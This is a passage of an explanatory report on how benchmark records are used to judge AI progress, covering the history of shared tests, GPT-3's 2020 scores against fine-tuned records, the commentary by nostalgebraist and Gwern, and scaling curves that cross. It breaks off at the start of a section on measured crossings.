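# Benchmark records as a measure of AI progress, and what they miss when a scaled-up model does not hold them

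## What is a benchmark record, and why is it used to judge AI progress?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The best published score on a benchmark, under given rules and at a given date, is called the state of the art (SOTA), and a system that beats it sets a record. When a laboratory presents a new model, most people look first at the table comparing its scores with those of its rivals, and they tend to consider the model a disappointment if it leads on few benchmarks. This habit is older than today's language models and has good reasons behind it, but some models are hard to judge this way. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, scored below the records on most language tests but still changed how the field worked. GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in 2025, scored below smaller rivals, and people still disagree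 about what that meant.

### A test made of handwritten digits

MNIST, one of the simplest benchmarks, is a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and the task is to name the digit in each one. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of AI research, traces it to Bell Labs in 1993. Researchers there improved a dataset from NIST, the US standards agency, and offered the new version to anyone working on computer vision.

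A program learns from 60,000 training images of digits, each labelled with the right answer. Its makers then run it on 10,000 other images, the test set, whose answers played no part in the learning. Without this split, a program could score perfectly by memorising. The metric here is accuracy, the share of test digits the program names correctly, so a program that gets 9,900 right scores 99 per cent. A public list of all the programs ranked by score is called a leaderboard.

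Suppose a new program gets 9,905 digits right and its makers claim the state of the art. The claim holds for this dataset, but digits from another country's schools might reverse the ranking. It also holds for this metric, which treats all mistakes alike, whereas a bank that reads cheques might prefer a program that declines to guess at a smudge. The claim depends on the rules, such as whether competitors may add distorted copies of the training images or pool the votes of several programs. It also depends on resources, since one team may have used a hundred times as much computation as another. The claim no longer holds once somebody publishes a better score.

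Chance also affects the score. For a program with a true accuracy of *p* on a test of *n* items, the standard error of the score is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). With *p* at 0.99 and *n* at 10,000, that is about a tenth of a percentage point, twice the new program's winning margin. A more careful check would look only at the digits on which the two programs disagree, but even then a lead of five images would rarely be strong evidence that the new program is better. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI*, asks authors to report the dataset, protocol, metric, resource budget and statistical uncertainty with any claim to the state of the art.

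Language models learn most of what they know from data outside a benchmark's own training set. In pre-training, the first and most general stage, a model learns to predict text from an enormous body of it. Developers may then fine-tune the model by training it further, often on labelled examples of one task. This changes its weights, or parameters, which are the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned. Or they may leave the weights unchanged and put the task in the prompt. Testing with a few worked examples in the prompt is called few-shot evaluation, and testing with none is called zero-shot. A fine-tuned score and a few-shot score therefore measure rather different things, even on the same questions.

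A scaling curve shows how a model's error or score changes with the amount of computation, data or parameters used to build it. A benchmark is saturated when the top scores are so close to the ceiling that it no longer separates models, as happened with MNIST long ago. Contamination is the presence of test items, or near copies, in a model's training data. It is a constant concern for models trained on web data, because most benchmarks are also on the web.

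### How shared tests came to settle disputes

For its first three decades, AI research did not judge progress by benchmark records. Rival groups demonstrated their programs on "toy problems" such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and Koch and Peterson describe funding as based largely on reputation. Programme managers at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency and the field's main funder, often lacked the expertise to assess the work. They judged talks partly by how nervous the speaker seemed and by the other grantees' facial expressions. Funding fell sharply in the late 1980s after years of inflated promises.

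In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared the appeal of speech recognition to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and funding for the field almost disappeared. So when DARPA's Allen Sears wanted to try again in 1985, on a small budget, he proposed a contest. Each team's program would transcribe recordings the team had never heard, the most accurate program would win the grant, and everyone would share their methods. One researcher complained that it was "like being in first grade again." The approach became formally known as the common task framework.

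The surviving papers show that much of the work was administrative. According to DARPA's account of a March 1987 workshop in San Diego, Sears told teams from Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Texas Instruments, the engineering firm BBN and elsewhere to expect considerable attention to performance evaluation and databases. For the June 1988 round, Pallett, of the National Bureau of Standards, specified common test material, one format for recording each system's output, and one standard method for comparing that output with the right answer.

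The first contest, in 1987, compared a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon with a statistical system from BBN that used a hidden Markov model. Such models estimate from data which words most likely produced a stretch of sound, and linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering." The statistical system won narrowly, possibly by luck. The next year five more teams joined, and it won decisively. Everybody knew that word accuracy was a crude measure that ignored meaning and grammar, but according to Koch and Peterson, it settled a choice between two approaches that years of argument had not. DARPA then applied the same scheme to machine translation, with NIST keeping the test data hidden and doing the scoring.

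Universities adopted the idea without a funder requiring it. David Aha, then a graduate student, created a public repository of datasets at UCI, and researchers began to rank algorithms by their results on the held-out portions. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls this the "dataset-as-benchmark paradigm." Eventually, a state-of-the-art result was almost required for publication at the major conferences.

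ImageNet came next. It was a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs with an annual competition from 2010 to 2017. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network, won with an error rate more than ten percentage points lower than any other entry's. Its design was close to that of a network from 1989, but it was much larger, with eight layers and 60 million parameters compared with three hidden layers and about 10,000 parameters. The team could train a network of this size because they used graphics cards. The result surprised most of the field. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) notes that mainstream researchers had regarded deep networks as impractical to compute and lacking in theoretical elegance. From 2013, papers on neural networks multiplied while work on rival methods stagnated.

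Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, thinks the record itself had a lot to do with the success of AlexNet's descendants. Later work produced other architectures that needed less computing power, were easier to explain and could have delivered the same jump. If one of them had entered in 2012, he argues, it might have attracted the money and talent that went to AlexNet's descendants. Koch and Peterson disagree, arguing that the rival families of the day could not exploit graphics cards or large datasets to the same degree. The two positions partly concern different rivals, and nobody can rerun 2012 to test them. But a prominent record is clearly evidence about a method and also steers people towards it, which makes the method's later success harder to read as proof that the judges picked the best one.

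GLUE, and later its harder successor SuperGLUE, played the same role in language research. Each combined several tests of language understanding into one overall score. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which also promotes its own testing platform, cites SuperGLUE as an example of rapid saturation because language models reached its ceiling shortly after its release.

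### What the criterion has going for it

The simplest merit of a benchmark is that it is public. Anyone with a better program can quickly show that it is better, and a researcher's reputation can't raise the score. Iranmanesh (2026) describes benchmarking as a pragmatic alternative to settling what intelligence is, which had obvious appeal for a field that had spent thirty years on that question.

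Donoho credits the speed of machine learning to the combination of shared data, shared code that anyone can rerun, and open challenges with a leaderboard. A researcher can reproduce a new result within minutes of hearing about it, then change one thing and see whether the score changes. He argues that fields that share data and code but run no challenges advance more slowly because they lack a single quantity for many people to focus on. This is an opinion based on comparing fields that also differ in other ways, including funding, since most of the slower fields never received billions of dollars. Still, the cost of trying an idea did fall sharply, though it has risen again at the top end. Wohnig and colleagues mention reports of companies spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on computation for one benchmark, ARC-AGI.

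Model rankings have held up across datasets, which is a better reason than convenience to judge progress by benchmark records. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reviews several checks of this. Models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, as on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order. The scores did not carry over, so a record on one image test was decent evidence about which method was better elsewhere but poor evidence about how well it would do there.

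The essay doesn't extend this reassurance to language models. Their preparation for a test varies and is mostly unknown, so a weaker model may score higher because it was better prepared. Researchers seem aware of the problem but look at the rankings anyway. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists for *The Trust Paradox* and found deep distrust of leaderboards but continued use of them as a rough guide. Those who worked on language reported pressure to compare against the state of the art, while those in human–computer interaction or systems and privacy reported none. With only eight participants, recruited largely through one university, the study can't establish how common this is.

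### Level, rank, slope and breadth

Part of the trouble is that readers want several different things from a score, including how good a system is now (its level) and which system is first (its rank). The ImageNet checks show that these need separate evidence, because models kept their rank across datasets even though their level changed.

Slope is how fast a method improves as it gets more data, computation or parameters. Suppose two imaginary programs read digits. The first has an error of 4 per cent after 1,000 training images, 3 per cent after 10,000 and 2.25 per cent after 100,000. The second's error falls from 12 to 6 to 3 per cent over the same range. The first holds the record at all three sizes, but each tenfold increase in data cuts its error by a quarter and the second's by half. If both trends continue, which is hard to predict, the second will lead at a million images, with an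 error of 1.5 per cent against 1.7.

Early machine-learning papers often printed a "learning curve," a plot of accuracy against the number of training examples. Koch and Peterson show that tables of accuracy alone, with the winner in bold, have largely replaced it. The change suits some methods better than others. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of the critical literature, repeats Koch and Peterson's argument that when researchers need a state-of-the-art score to publish in a prestigious venue, the safe choice is to make a small improvement to the leading method.

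Breadth is the number of different tasks a system can handle. A digit reader with 99 per cent accuracy can't read a letter of the alphabet, while a language model that does a thousand tasks passably from a prompt may hold no records. A record shows only a system's rank and level on one test. Researchers have to test the same method at several sizes to measure slope, and on many tasks to measure breadth.

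### From a score to a solved problem

Even on its own test, a record can support claims of very different strength. Qiu, who writes about image processing, separates five kinds: numerical, comparative, mechanistic, generalization and problem-progress claims. On the digit test, these levels might look like this.

1. *Numerical*: the program got 9,905 digits right, and another group that reruns it gets the same result.
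2. *Comparative*: it beats its rival when both have the same data, computation and tuning.
3. *Mechanistic*: the gain comes from the new idea its makers credit, and would disappear without it.
4. *Generalization*: the advantage survives on other people's handwriting and other scanners.
5. *Problem progress*: post offices and banks now misread fewer digits.

Each step up needs evidence that the step below doesn't supply. Qiu's field has a good example of a failure near the top. Many benchmarks for sharpening low-resolution photographs start from a sharp image and shrink it digitally, so the winning program is the one that best undoes digital shrinking. A real camera loses detail differently, through its optics and sensor, so that program can be systematically wrong when restoring real photographs. Qiu adds that a method with a slightly lower score may be the larger advance if it handles unfamiliar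 cameras or indicates where its output is uncertain.

In the rest of this report, a major shift means either a change in which methods produce most later gains or a large expansion in what AI systems can do. A higher score alone doesn't qualify. The definition is awkward to apply on release day because we can only tell whether a method produces most later gains after those gains have happened.

Statistical speech recognition and AlexNet each had a contest victory near the start, but by very different margins. Koch and Peterson explain the usual way to read a leaderboard, which treats small gains as routine science and big leaps as the mark of a major innovation. AlexNet fits that reading perfectly. The 1987 speech result doesn't, because a narrow win that might have been a fluke went to the approach that would later take over. Both methods were also lucky to be ahead, even if only just, when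 people began to pay attention. The leaderboard gives no such help to a method that is still behind at that point, however fast it is improving.

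## What did GPT-3's benchmark scores show in 2020, and what did they miss?

OpenAI released *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) on 28 May 2020, without a blog post or press campaign. The paper described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and reported its scores on more than two dozen standard datasets and some tests the team had devised itself. GPT-3 beat the record on a few of the standard datasets but trailed it on most, sometimes by more than 40 points.

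### A hundred times the size of GPT-2

GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, came out in 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next piece of text, then tested it zero-shot, on tasks it had not been prepared for. To get a summary, for instance, the researchers put "tl;dr" after an article and used whatever GPT-2 wrote next. Its scores were poor. It correctly answered 4 per cent of the questions in Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage in the form of a conversation, it was more than 35 points behind the record of early 2020. In *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) compared GPT-2 to a child prodigy. He was impressed that it did as well as it did with so little preparation.

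GPT-3 kept almost the same design as GPT-2. The main change was that alternate layers relate each word only to nearby words rather than to everything before it. Otherwise the models differed in size, with GPT-3 having 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and ten times as many as any earlier model that uses all its parameters at once. Its training text came to 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from filtered web pages, with the rest from two collections of books and English Wikipedia. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions, with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens, so they could plot how performance changed with size across eight models, which a single leaderboard entry cannot show.

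The simplest measure of a language model is how well it predicts text it has not seen. Researchers express this as a loss, the average of −log *p* over the test text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. They had already found that the loss follows a power law in the computation *C* used for training, roughly *L* = *aC*<sup>−*b*</sup>, so every tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss by about the same percentage. The GPT-3 family of models extended the range of computation by another factor of a hundred, and the loss stayed close to the power law.

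GPT-3 did set one record by a large margin, for predicting text. Perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. GPT-3 had a perplexity of 20.5 on the Penn Treebank, a collection that predates the modern internet. The previous best zero-shot result was GPT-2's 35.8. But it was hard to say how much this record mattered, because nobody knew which abilities a model with a perplexity of 20 would have that a model at 35 lacked.

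### How a prompt turns into a score

GPT-3's weights stayed the same throughout the tests. For each question, the testers drew worked examples at random, usually from the benchmark's training set, and put them in the prompt before the question. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at once, which typically left room for 10 to 100 examples. The testers also ran each test with one example, and with no examples, only an instruction in plain English.

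To score GPT-3 on multiple-choice questions, the testers calculated how probable each option was as a continuation of the prompt and counted the most probable one as its choice. They usually averaged per token so that long answers weren't at a disadvantage. On three datasets they instead used the ratio P(option | question) / P(option | "Answer:"), so that an option couldn't win just because its wording was common in general. For open questions, GPT-3 wrote an answer, and the testers compared it with the reference answer.

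Such details can change a score a lot. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage when doing so requires having read the whole passage. A plain language model has no signal that the passage should end after one more word, so it gives some probability to longer continuations. When Brown and colleagues recast the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises and put solved ones in the prompt, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2 per cent to 86.4. The previous record was 68.0, held by a model with 17 billion parameters. In the new format, even the version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters beat it. A good part of GPT-3's 18-point gain over the record therefore came from elicitation (the prompting, tools and effort used to get a model's best performance) rather than size.

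Shortly before GPT-3, other researchers had also used LAMBADA as evidence against scaling. Doubling the size of the record-holding model had gained only 1.5 points on it, and they concluded that ever more hardware and data weren't the way forward. GPT-3 beat the record by 8 points, even without the new format.

### The scores beside the records

The table compares GPT-3's few-shot scores with the best published results of the time. Nearly all the record holders were models fine-tuned for the specific task.

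| Benchmark | Task | GPT-3, few-shot | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | Eight language tasks, averaged | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| WiC (part of SuperGLUE) | Does a word mean the same in two sentences? | 49.4 | 76.1 |
| COPA (part of SuperGLUE) | Pick the likelier cause or effect | 92.0 | 94.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science questions | 51.5 | 78.5 |
| RACE-h | High-school English exams | 46.8 | 90.0 |
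| DROP | Reading that involves numbers | 36.5 | 89.1 |
| CoQA | Conversation about a passage | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| HellaSwag | Pick the best ending | 79.3 | 85.6 |
| Natural Questions | Factual questions | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical common sense | 82.8 (possible contamination) | 79.4 |
| LAMBADA | Last word of a passage | 86.4 | 68.0 |

DROP and CoQA use F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, while most of the others use plain accuracy.

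The WiC score is no better than chance, and the researchers tried several other phrasings of the task without success. GPT-3 was also weak on other tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Brown and colleagues suggested that this was because GPT-3 reads from left to right. Many of the best fine-tuned models resembled BERT, a 2018 Google model that reads a passage in both directions, which may help with looking back and comparing. They guessed that a two-directional model of GPT-3's size would do better after fine-tuning. So some of GPT-3's deficit may have come from a design choice, and that part would be poor evidence about scaling.

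GPT-3's record on TriviaQA is more impressive than its three-point margin suggests. The previous best system was fine-tuned and could search 21 million documents for the answer, while GPT-3 had to answer from memory, without fine-tuning. The best earlier score from memory alone was 60.5.

GPT-3's record on PIQA is less certain. OpenAI had tried to remove test items from the training data, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. The researchers instead flagged every benchmark item that shared a run of about 13 words with the training data and scored GPT-3 again on the rest. Most scores hardly changed. On PIQA, they flagged 29 per cent of the items, and GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the clean ones. Subtracting 3 points from its original score of 82.8 leaves almost no lead over the old record, though we don't know how the previous record holder would have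 scored on the same items. The flagged items may have been easier, since a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop. The researchers couldn't prove this and marked the result with an asterisk.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, did not claim records for translation from French and German into English, even though the model's few-shot scores were higher than the best supervised results found for comparison. The paper cites unfamiliarity with the translation literature and a suspicion that nobody was competing on these benchmarks any more.

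### 32 examples or 125,000

The SuperGLUE row of the table compares systems given very different numbers of labelled examples. BERT-Large, which scored 69.0, learned from the benchmark's own training sets, which held about 125,000 examples. GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples of each task in its prompt, or 256 across the eight tasks. On the development set, the part of a benchmark that researchers use for tuning, it needed fewer than eight examples per task to overtake BERT-Large. Brown and colleagues also compared it with BERT++, a version of BERT-Large trained on an extra half a million examples from related datasets. BERT++ improved on BERT-Large by about as much as GPT-3 improved when its prompt held eight examples instead of one.

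The contrast between 256 examples and 125,000 is a little less stark than it looks. On six of the eight tasks, the testers drew a new set of 32 examples for every question, so the whole test used far more than 256, although GPT-3 kept nothing from one question to the next. Several SuperGLUE tasks also have tiny training sets, so most of the 125,000 examples come from a few tasks. GPT-3 also had big advantages in size and computation. It had about 500 times as many parameters as BERT-Large, and its training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a thousand trillion operations per second), compared with about 50 for RoBERTa-Large, an improved BERT.

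Still, a fine-tuned score only measures how well a model does a task once somebody has collected thousands of labelled answers. For most things people want done with text, they have almost no labelled answers, and a few-shot score measures how well a model does in that situation. Nobody has a labelled dataset for critiquing a short story, for instance, which is one of the paper's examples. Benchmarks nearly always come with a training set, so a table of benchmark records covers the tasks where fine-tuning is possible and leaves out the ones where GPT-3 had its main advantage.

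### Examples helped larger models more

Averaged over 42 benchmarks, zero-shot scores rose steadily with model size, and few-shot scores rose faster. Brown and colleagues warned against reading much into the average, but they saw the same pattern in many individual tasks. On LAMBADA, fill-in-the-blank examples lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points and raised the largest model's by 10. On analogy questions from the old SAT, the American college entrance exam, GPT-3 scored 53.7 per cent with no examples, 59.1 with one and 65.2 with several, while college applicants averaged 57. The smaller models improved much less with examples.

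"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, suggests that larger models might be better "meta-learners", meaning that during training they pick up a general ability to work out a task from examples, as well as facts and skills. The most suggestive evidence comes from tests invented for the paper. In one, GPT-3 had to recover a word after a random punctuation mark or space was inserted between its letters. It recovered 8 per cent of the words with no examples, 45 per cent with one and 67 per cent with a hundred. Such puzzles are rare on the web, so GPT-3 probably hadn't learned the task beforehand.

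Elsewhere the pattern was weaker. Examples made almost no difference on ARC-Challenge or on the Winograd schemas, a classic test of working out what a pronoun refers to. None of the models could reverse the letters of a word, however many examples they were given. A widening gap between scores with and without examples is also to be expected as models grow, because a small model that is guessing scores about the same either way, and the gap can only grow once some larger model can do the task. The researchers also admitted that they couldn't tell whether GPT-3 was learning a new task from its prompt or recognising one it had met in training. They supposed that this varied by task, with translation necessarily learned in training and word unscrambling possibly learned from the prompt.

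### A bigger GPT-2, or a qualitative leap

nostalgebraist was an enthusiastic user of GPT-2 and had built a blog bot on it, so he had no quarrel with language models. His complaint was that GPT-3 was just a bigger GPT-2. In his view GPT-2 had been a fundamental advance because it showed the power of making a transformer (the type of neural network behind all these models) much larger, at a time when people didn't know about it. By 2020 everyone did. Several groups had published larger and larger transformers, and he thought the last few had as good a claim to the name "GPT-3" as this one.

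He wasn't impressed by the numbers either. Transformers had made the GLUE benchmark so easy that researchers had to build a harder one, SuperGLUE, and GPT-3 didn't do very well on it. In the plot of its SuperGLUE score against the number of examples, he saw a rise from zero examples to one and then a nearly flat line. Brown and colleagues described the same plot as a steady improvement.

His best argument is about arithmetic, one of the paper's own tests of few-shot ability. The prompts contained 50 solved problems. If GPT-3 had learned to add during training, a couple of examples would have been enough to show it that the task was addition. If it was working out what the plus sign meant from the examples, then it was a general reasoner, and he couldn't understand why the researchers weren't emphasizing that. Either way, he doubted that the fiftieth example could add anything to the first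 forty-nine. The researchers gave little attention to the test he found most remarkable, in which they gave GPT-3 definitions of made-up words and asked it to use each one in a sentence. All five of its attempts were at least plausible, but the researchers never repeated the test on a larger sample or scored it.

In the comments under the post, he also objected that, in his work, spending a few days labelling examples of the exact problem usually worked better than anything he could do without them. Few-shot prompting meant spending that time searching for the right prompt instead, and it gave a worse result while using much more computing power.

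The independent writer Gwern Branwen, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, found the same results scary. He had expected scaling to become hard to justify at around 100 billion parameters, because the curves seemed to him to start bending with the large models just before GPT-3. GPT-3 was nearly twice that size, and the curve hadn't bent. He was most struck by how crude GPT-3 was. Its architecture dated from 2018, its training consisted of guessing the next word of web pages, and he thought its benchmark scores suffered from bad prompts and from a way of splitting up text that made arithmetic harder. He reasoned that if such a crude model was still improving on schedule, there was a lot of room left for improvement. He also saw room to spend more, since he put the training cost at around $5 million and thought that models with trillions of parameters might be possible for $10 million to $100 million.

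Gwern granted that GPT-3 didn't set a record on every task, but he thought records were the wrong thing to ask about. He found it odd that standard tests had largely missed a "qualitative leap." The scores on Penn Treebank, LAMBADA and Winogrande (a harder version of the Winograd schemas) would not lead a reader to expect the poems, jokes and mostly working programming tutorials that he was reading. The few-shot results might, but only if the reader already thought few-shot learning was important. He wanted someone to build a benchmark for flexible text generation.

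Much of this reading rests on samples and one reader's impression of them, which is its weak point. The paper does include one relevant measurement, a test in which around 80 Americans per model tried to tell generated short news articles from real ones. They were right 52 per cent of the time with GPT-3, barely better than guessing, and 86 per cent of the time with a deliberately bad model. Accuracy tended to fall as the models got larger. This was not an ordinary benchmark result, and there was no record to compare it with. A model that can write 200 words of news that people mistake for real may also still be some way from being useful.

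Neither nostalgebraist nor Gwern thought standard benchmarks were the right way to judge GPT-3. Nostalgebraist had already seen GPT-2 use words with subtlety and pick up hints in a prompt, so he learned little that he cared about from the paper's benchmark tables. Gwern thought GPT-3 could do new things that the tables didn't show. They disagreed about how much had changed between the two models and whether anyone would ever use few-shot prompting for real work.

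In the top-voted comment on the post, Daniel Kokotajlo took a more modest view. The post's author paraphrased him as saying that GPT-3 confirmed a familiar prediction that nobody had tested at this size. That seems about right for what could be known in May 2020. The confirmation still mattered because the prediction could have failed, and researchers had been arguing in print that the trend was running out.

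### Sudden jumps or noise

The commenters also argued about whether few-shot ability was levelling off. nostalgebraist found that the curves for many individual tasks, including WiC, were mostly flat by 175 billion parameters and still far below the fine-tuned records. Another commenter replied that scores on some tasks rose after being flat or erratic in smaller models. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, scores were flat from 2.6 to 13 billion parameters and then jumped at 175 billion. On CB, a small test of whether a text commits its writer to a claim, scores fluctuated and then jumped. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, scores showed only noise up to 2.6 billion parameters and then improved steadily.

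If that was right, a flat curve could mean either that the design would never work for a task or that the model was still too small. nostalgebraist thought this was a fair point, looked at the graphs again, and decided that he was seeing noise.

The size of a test affects how much a jump in score means. EleutherAI, a research group that built open models in the style of GPT-3, reported standard errors when it ran the same tasks on its own 2.7-billion-parameter model. The standard error on CB was about 6 points, which implies only about 55 questions. The difference between two models on a test that small has a standard error of around 9 points, so even a jump of 10 or 15 points means little. The standard error was 3 points on RTE and less than 1 on BoolQ. Luck with the questions therefore can't explain a large jump on BoolQ, although luck with the examples in the prompt might.

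Arithmetic is a much clearer case. Each test had 2,000 problems, which keeps the standard error to about one point. The model with 13 billion parameters got fewer than 10 per cent of three-digit additions right, and GPT-3 got 80.2 per cent. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain it, as only 17 of the 2,000 addition problems appeared in the training data in the forms Brown and colleagues searched for, and GPT-3's mistakes included forgetting to carry a one. So at least one jump was real. Whether it was sudden is another matter, because there was no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and the ability could have grown gradually over that range. (How far such jumps depend on the way tests are scored later became a debate of its own.)

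Others tried to extend the curves beyond GPT-3 and ran into the same shortage of data. *Predictions for GPT-N* extrapolates 63 benchmarks, counting subtypes, mostly by eye, and warns that eight model sizes leave a lot of uncertainty. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* rejects model size as the horizontal axis. All eight models were trained on 300 billion tokens, which wasn't the most efficient use of computation, so their scores don't show how well a model could do with a given amount of it. The paper instead plots scores against the loss and then extrapolates the loss.

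It also wasn't clear how much of GPT-3's weakness came from the way people were testing it. Brown and colleagues had left fine-tuning for later. EleutherAI fine-tuned its own model in one short run on all the tasks that had training sets, and was surprised that the results seemed mixed overall. In zero-shot tests afterwards, RTE rose from 52 per cent to 73. ANLI, a deliberately difficult test of the same skill on which GPT-3 had struggled, rose from around 34 to around 40. WiC barely moved, from 50.0 to 51.7, and accuracy on LAMBADA, which wasn't part of the training, fell from 62 to 39. This single run on a model 65 times smaller than GPT-3 doesn't show how GPT-3 itself would have responded to fine-tuning, but it suggests that the weak scores on sentence comparison had more than one cause.

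According to a later comment, somebody closed half of GPT-3's gap on WiC just by writing a better prompt. If so, GPT-3's score of 49.4 was partly a result of the prompt, and doesn't prove that the model couldn't do the task at all.

### What changed people's minds

Later in 2020, OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside users through an API, which let programmers send text to the model and get its continuation back. This seems to have helped the model's reputation more than any benchmark result did. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a 2022 follow-up, Gwern recalled that most of the first reactions were scornful because GPT-3 was over 100 times larger than GPT-2 but scored only moderately better. By his account, the public became interested once people could try the model themselves.

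The API also surprised nostalgebraist, as he wrote in a later review of his own post. He had assumed that few-shot prompting was only a way to demonstrate what a language model knew, because it seemed obvious to him that no one would do real work that way. He now saw that OpenAI had meant it literally and was planning for a future in which people would use language models by writing to them in ordinary language. He withdrew his complaint about the name. He also called his line about the least interesting transformer paper imaginable "just wrong," because it is valuable to learn what happens at a hundred times the scale even if nothing very new happens. He admitted that he had been too sure that large transformers are basically like small ones, and had wrongly thought this was a settled view.

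He kept his main criticisms, though. He still thought that calling few-shot prompting "meta-learning" had confused people, and that the paper mostly showed GPT-3 repeating what BERT could already do when it should have looked for things no model had done before. In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), he complained that almost everybody was either too impressed by scaling or not impressed enough. By his own account, both pieces hold that few-shot results are hard to interpret and that the scores are not very good. In 2020 he concluded from this that the paper was disappointing, and in 2021 that we don't know what GPT-3 can do and need tests closer to real use. The second conclusion is better, because a low score from a testing method that nobody quite understands is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

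Some researchers say the GPT-3 paper changed their minds immediately. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, later described its effect on him in a comment that the programmer Simon Willison reposted. In 2011, he wrote, progress had seemed limited by a lack of better algorithms, and he wouldn't have known what to do with a computer ten times larger. GPT-3 showed him a system that got better at a wide range of practical tasks simply by being bigger. He was recalling this years later, with the outcome known, but the lesson he describes is about improvement with size across many tasks and doesn't depend on GPT-3's leaderboard rank.

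Gwern was right about the scaling curves, but he wrongly expected few organisations to change their research plans because of GPT-3, much less start an arms race.

### What GPT-3 didn't do by itself

Not everything that language models did next can be credited to GPT-3. The 2020 model continued text, and it often had to be shown what kind of text was wanted. When Brown and colleagues gave it the opening of a news story, it often continued it as if it were a tweet and wrote replies. They had to put three complete articles in the prompt to get a fourth. On WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, it scored 14.4 per cent with only an instruction and 41.5 per cent with examples. Much of the knowledge was already in the model, but a person who simply asked a question would often not have got the answer.

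*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, said that scaling up pure text prediction would probably reach its limits. It listed possible additions, including learning the goal of training from people and fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. OpenAI took this route with InstructGPT in early 2022. It first fine-tuned GPT-3 on examples of people's requests with good responses, then trained it further on human judgments of which answers were better. The people OpenAI hired to compare answers preferred those of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, came out of the same line of work.

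So nostalgebraist was partly right about fine-tuning. It came back, but as one general course of training in following instructions, whereas the old practice had needed a new dataset and a new set of weights for every task. The later training built on the wide range of abilities a model already had from pre-training, and GPT-3's results had been early evidence that larger models would have more of these abilities. But the results did not indicate that a few months of human feedback could matter more to users than a hundredfold difference in size.

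## Why can a model trail the records and still be on the better path?

GPT-3 won over people like Karpathy because its abilities grew with size, which its leaderboard rankings did not show. A method can trail today and still overtake the leader later because it gains more from extra resources, as the second of the two imaginary digit readers does.

### Two curves that cross

Suppose method A's error is 0.30 × *C*<sup>−0.05</sup> and method B's is 0.60 × *C*<sup>−0.15</sup>, where *C* is the training computation, measured in multiples of a small first run.

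| Computation (*C*) | A's error | B's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| 100 | 23.8% | 30.1% |
| 1,024 | 21.2% | 21.2% |
| 10,000 | 18.9% | 15.1% |

A holds the record by more than six points at *C* = 100, so anyone choosing from the leaderboard would choose A, but B is ahead by almost four points at *C* = 10,000.

The curves meet where the two errors are equal, which gives *C*<sup>0.10</sup> = 2, so *C* = 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. In general, curves of the form *aC*<sup>−α</sup> and *bC*<sup>−β</sup> meet at *C* = (*b*/*a*)<sup>1/(β−α)</sup>. Because β−α is the denominator of the exponent, a small mistake in estimating it moves the meeting point a long way. If B's exponent is 0.10 instead of 0.15, the curves meet at 2<sup>20</sup>, or about one million. If it is 0.05 or less, B never catches up.

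That is slightly unfair to forecasters, because anybody who has run B at *C* = 100 knows that its error there is 30.1 per cent. If we keep that point fixed and change the slope from 0.15 to 0.10, the crossing moves from 1,024 to about 10,500. A forecaster would have to tell these two cases apart using smaller runs. At *C* = 10, B's error would be 42.5 per cent with the steeper slope and 37.9 per cent with the shallower one. If the steeper slope were the true one and chance lowered the measured error at *C* = 10 by two percentage points, the forecast crossing would move from 1,024 to about 1,900. So a trailing method can overtake the leader, but it is much harder to predict when.

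### Crossings that researchers have measured

Gwern calls this pattern "the curves cross" and treats GPT-3 as its latest example. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because Brown and colleagues plotted a curve only for their own method and compared it with fixed records. They showed that GPT-3 improved with scale, but not that it improved faster than a rival method. The older examples Gwern cites come closer to testing whether the curves cross.

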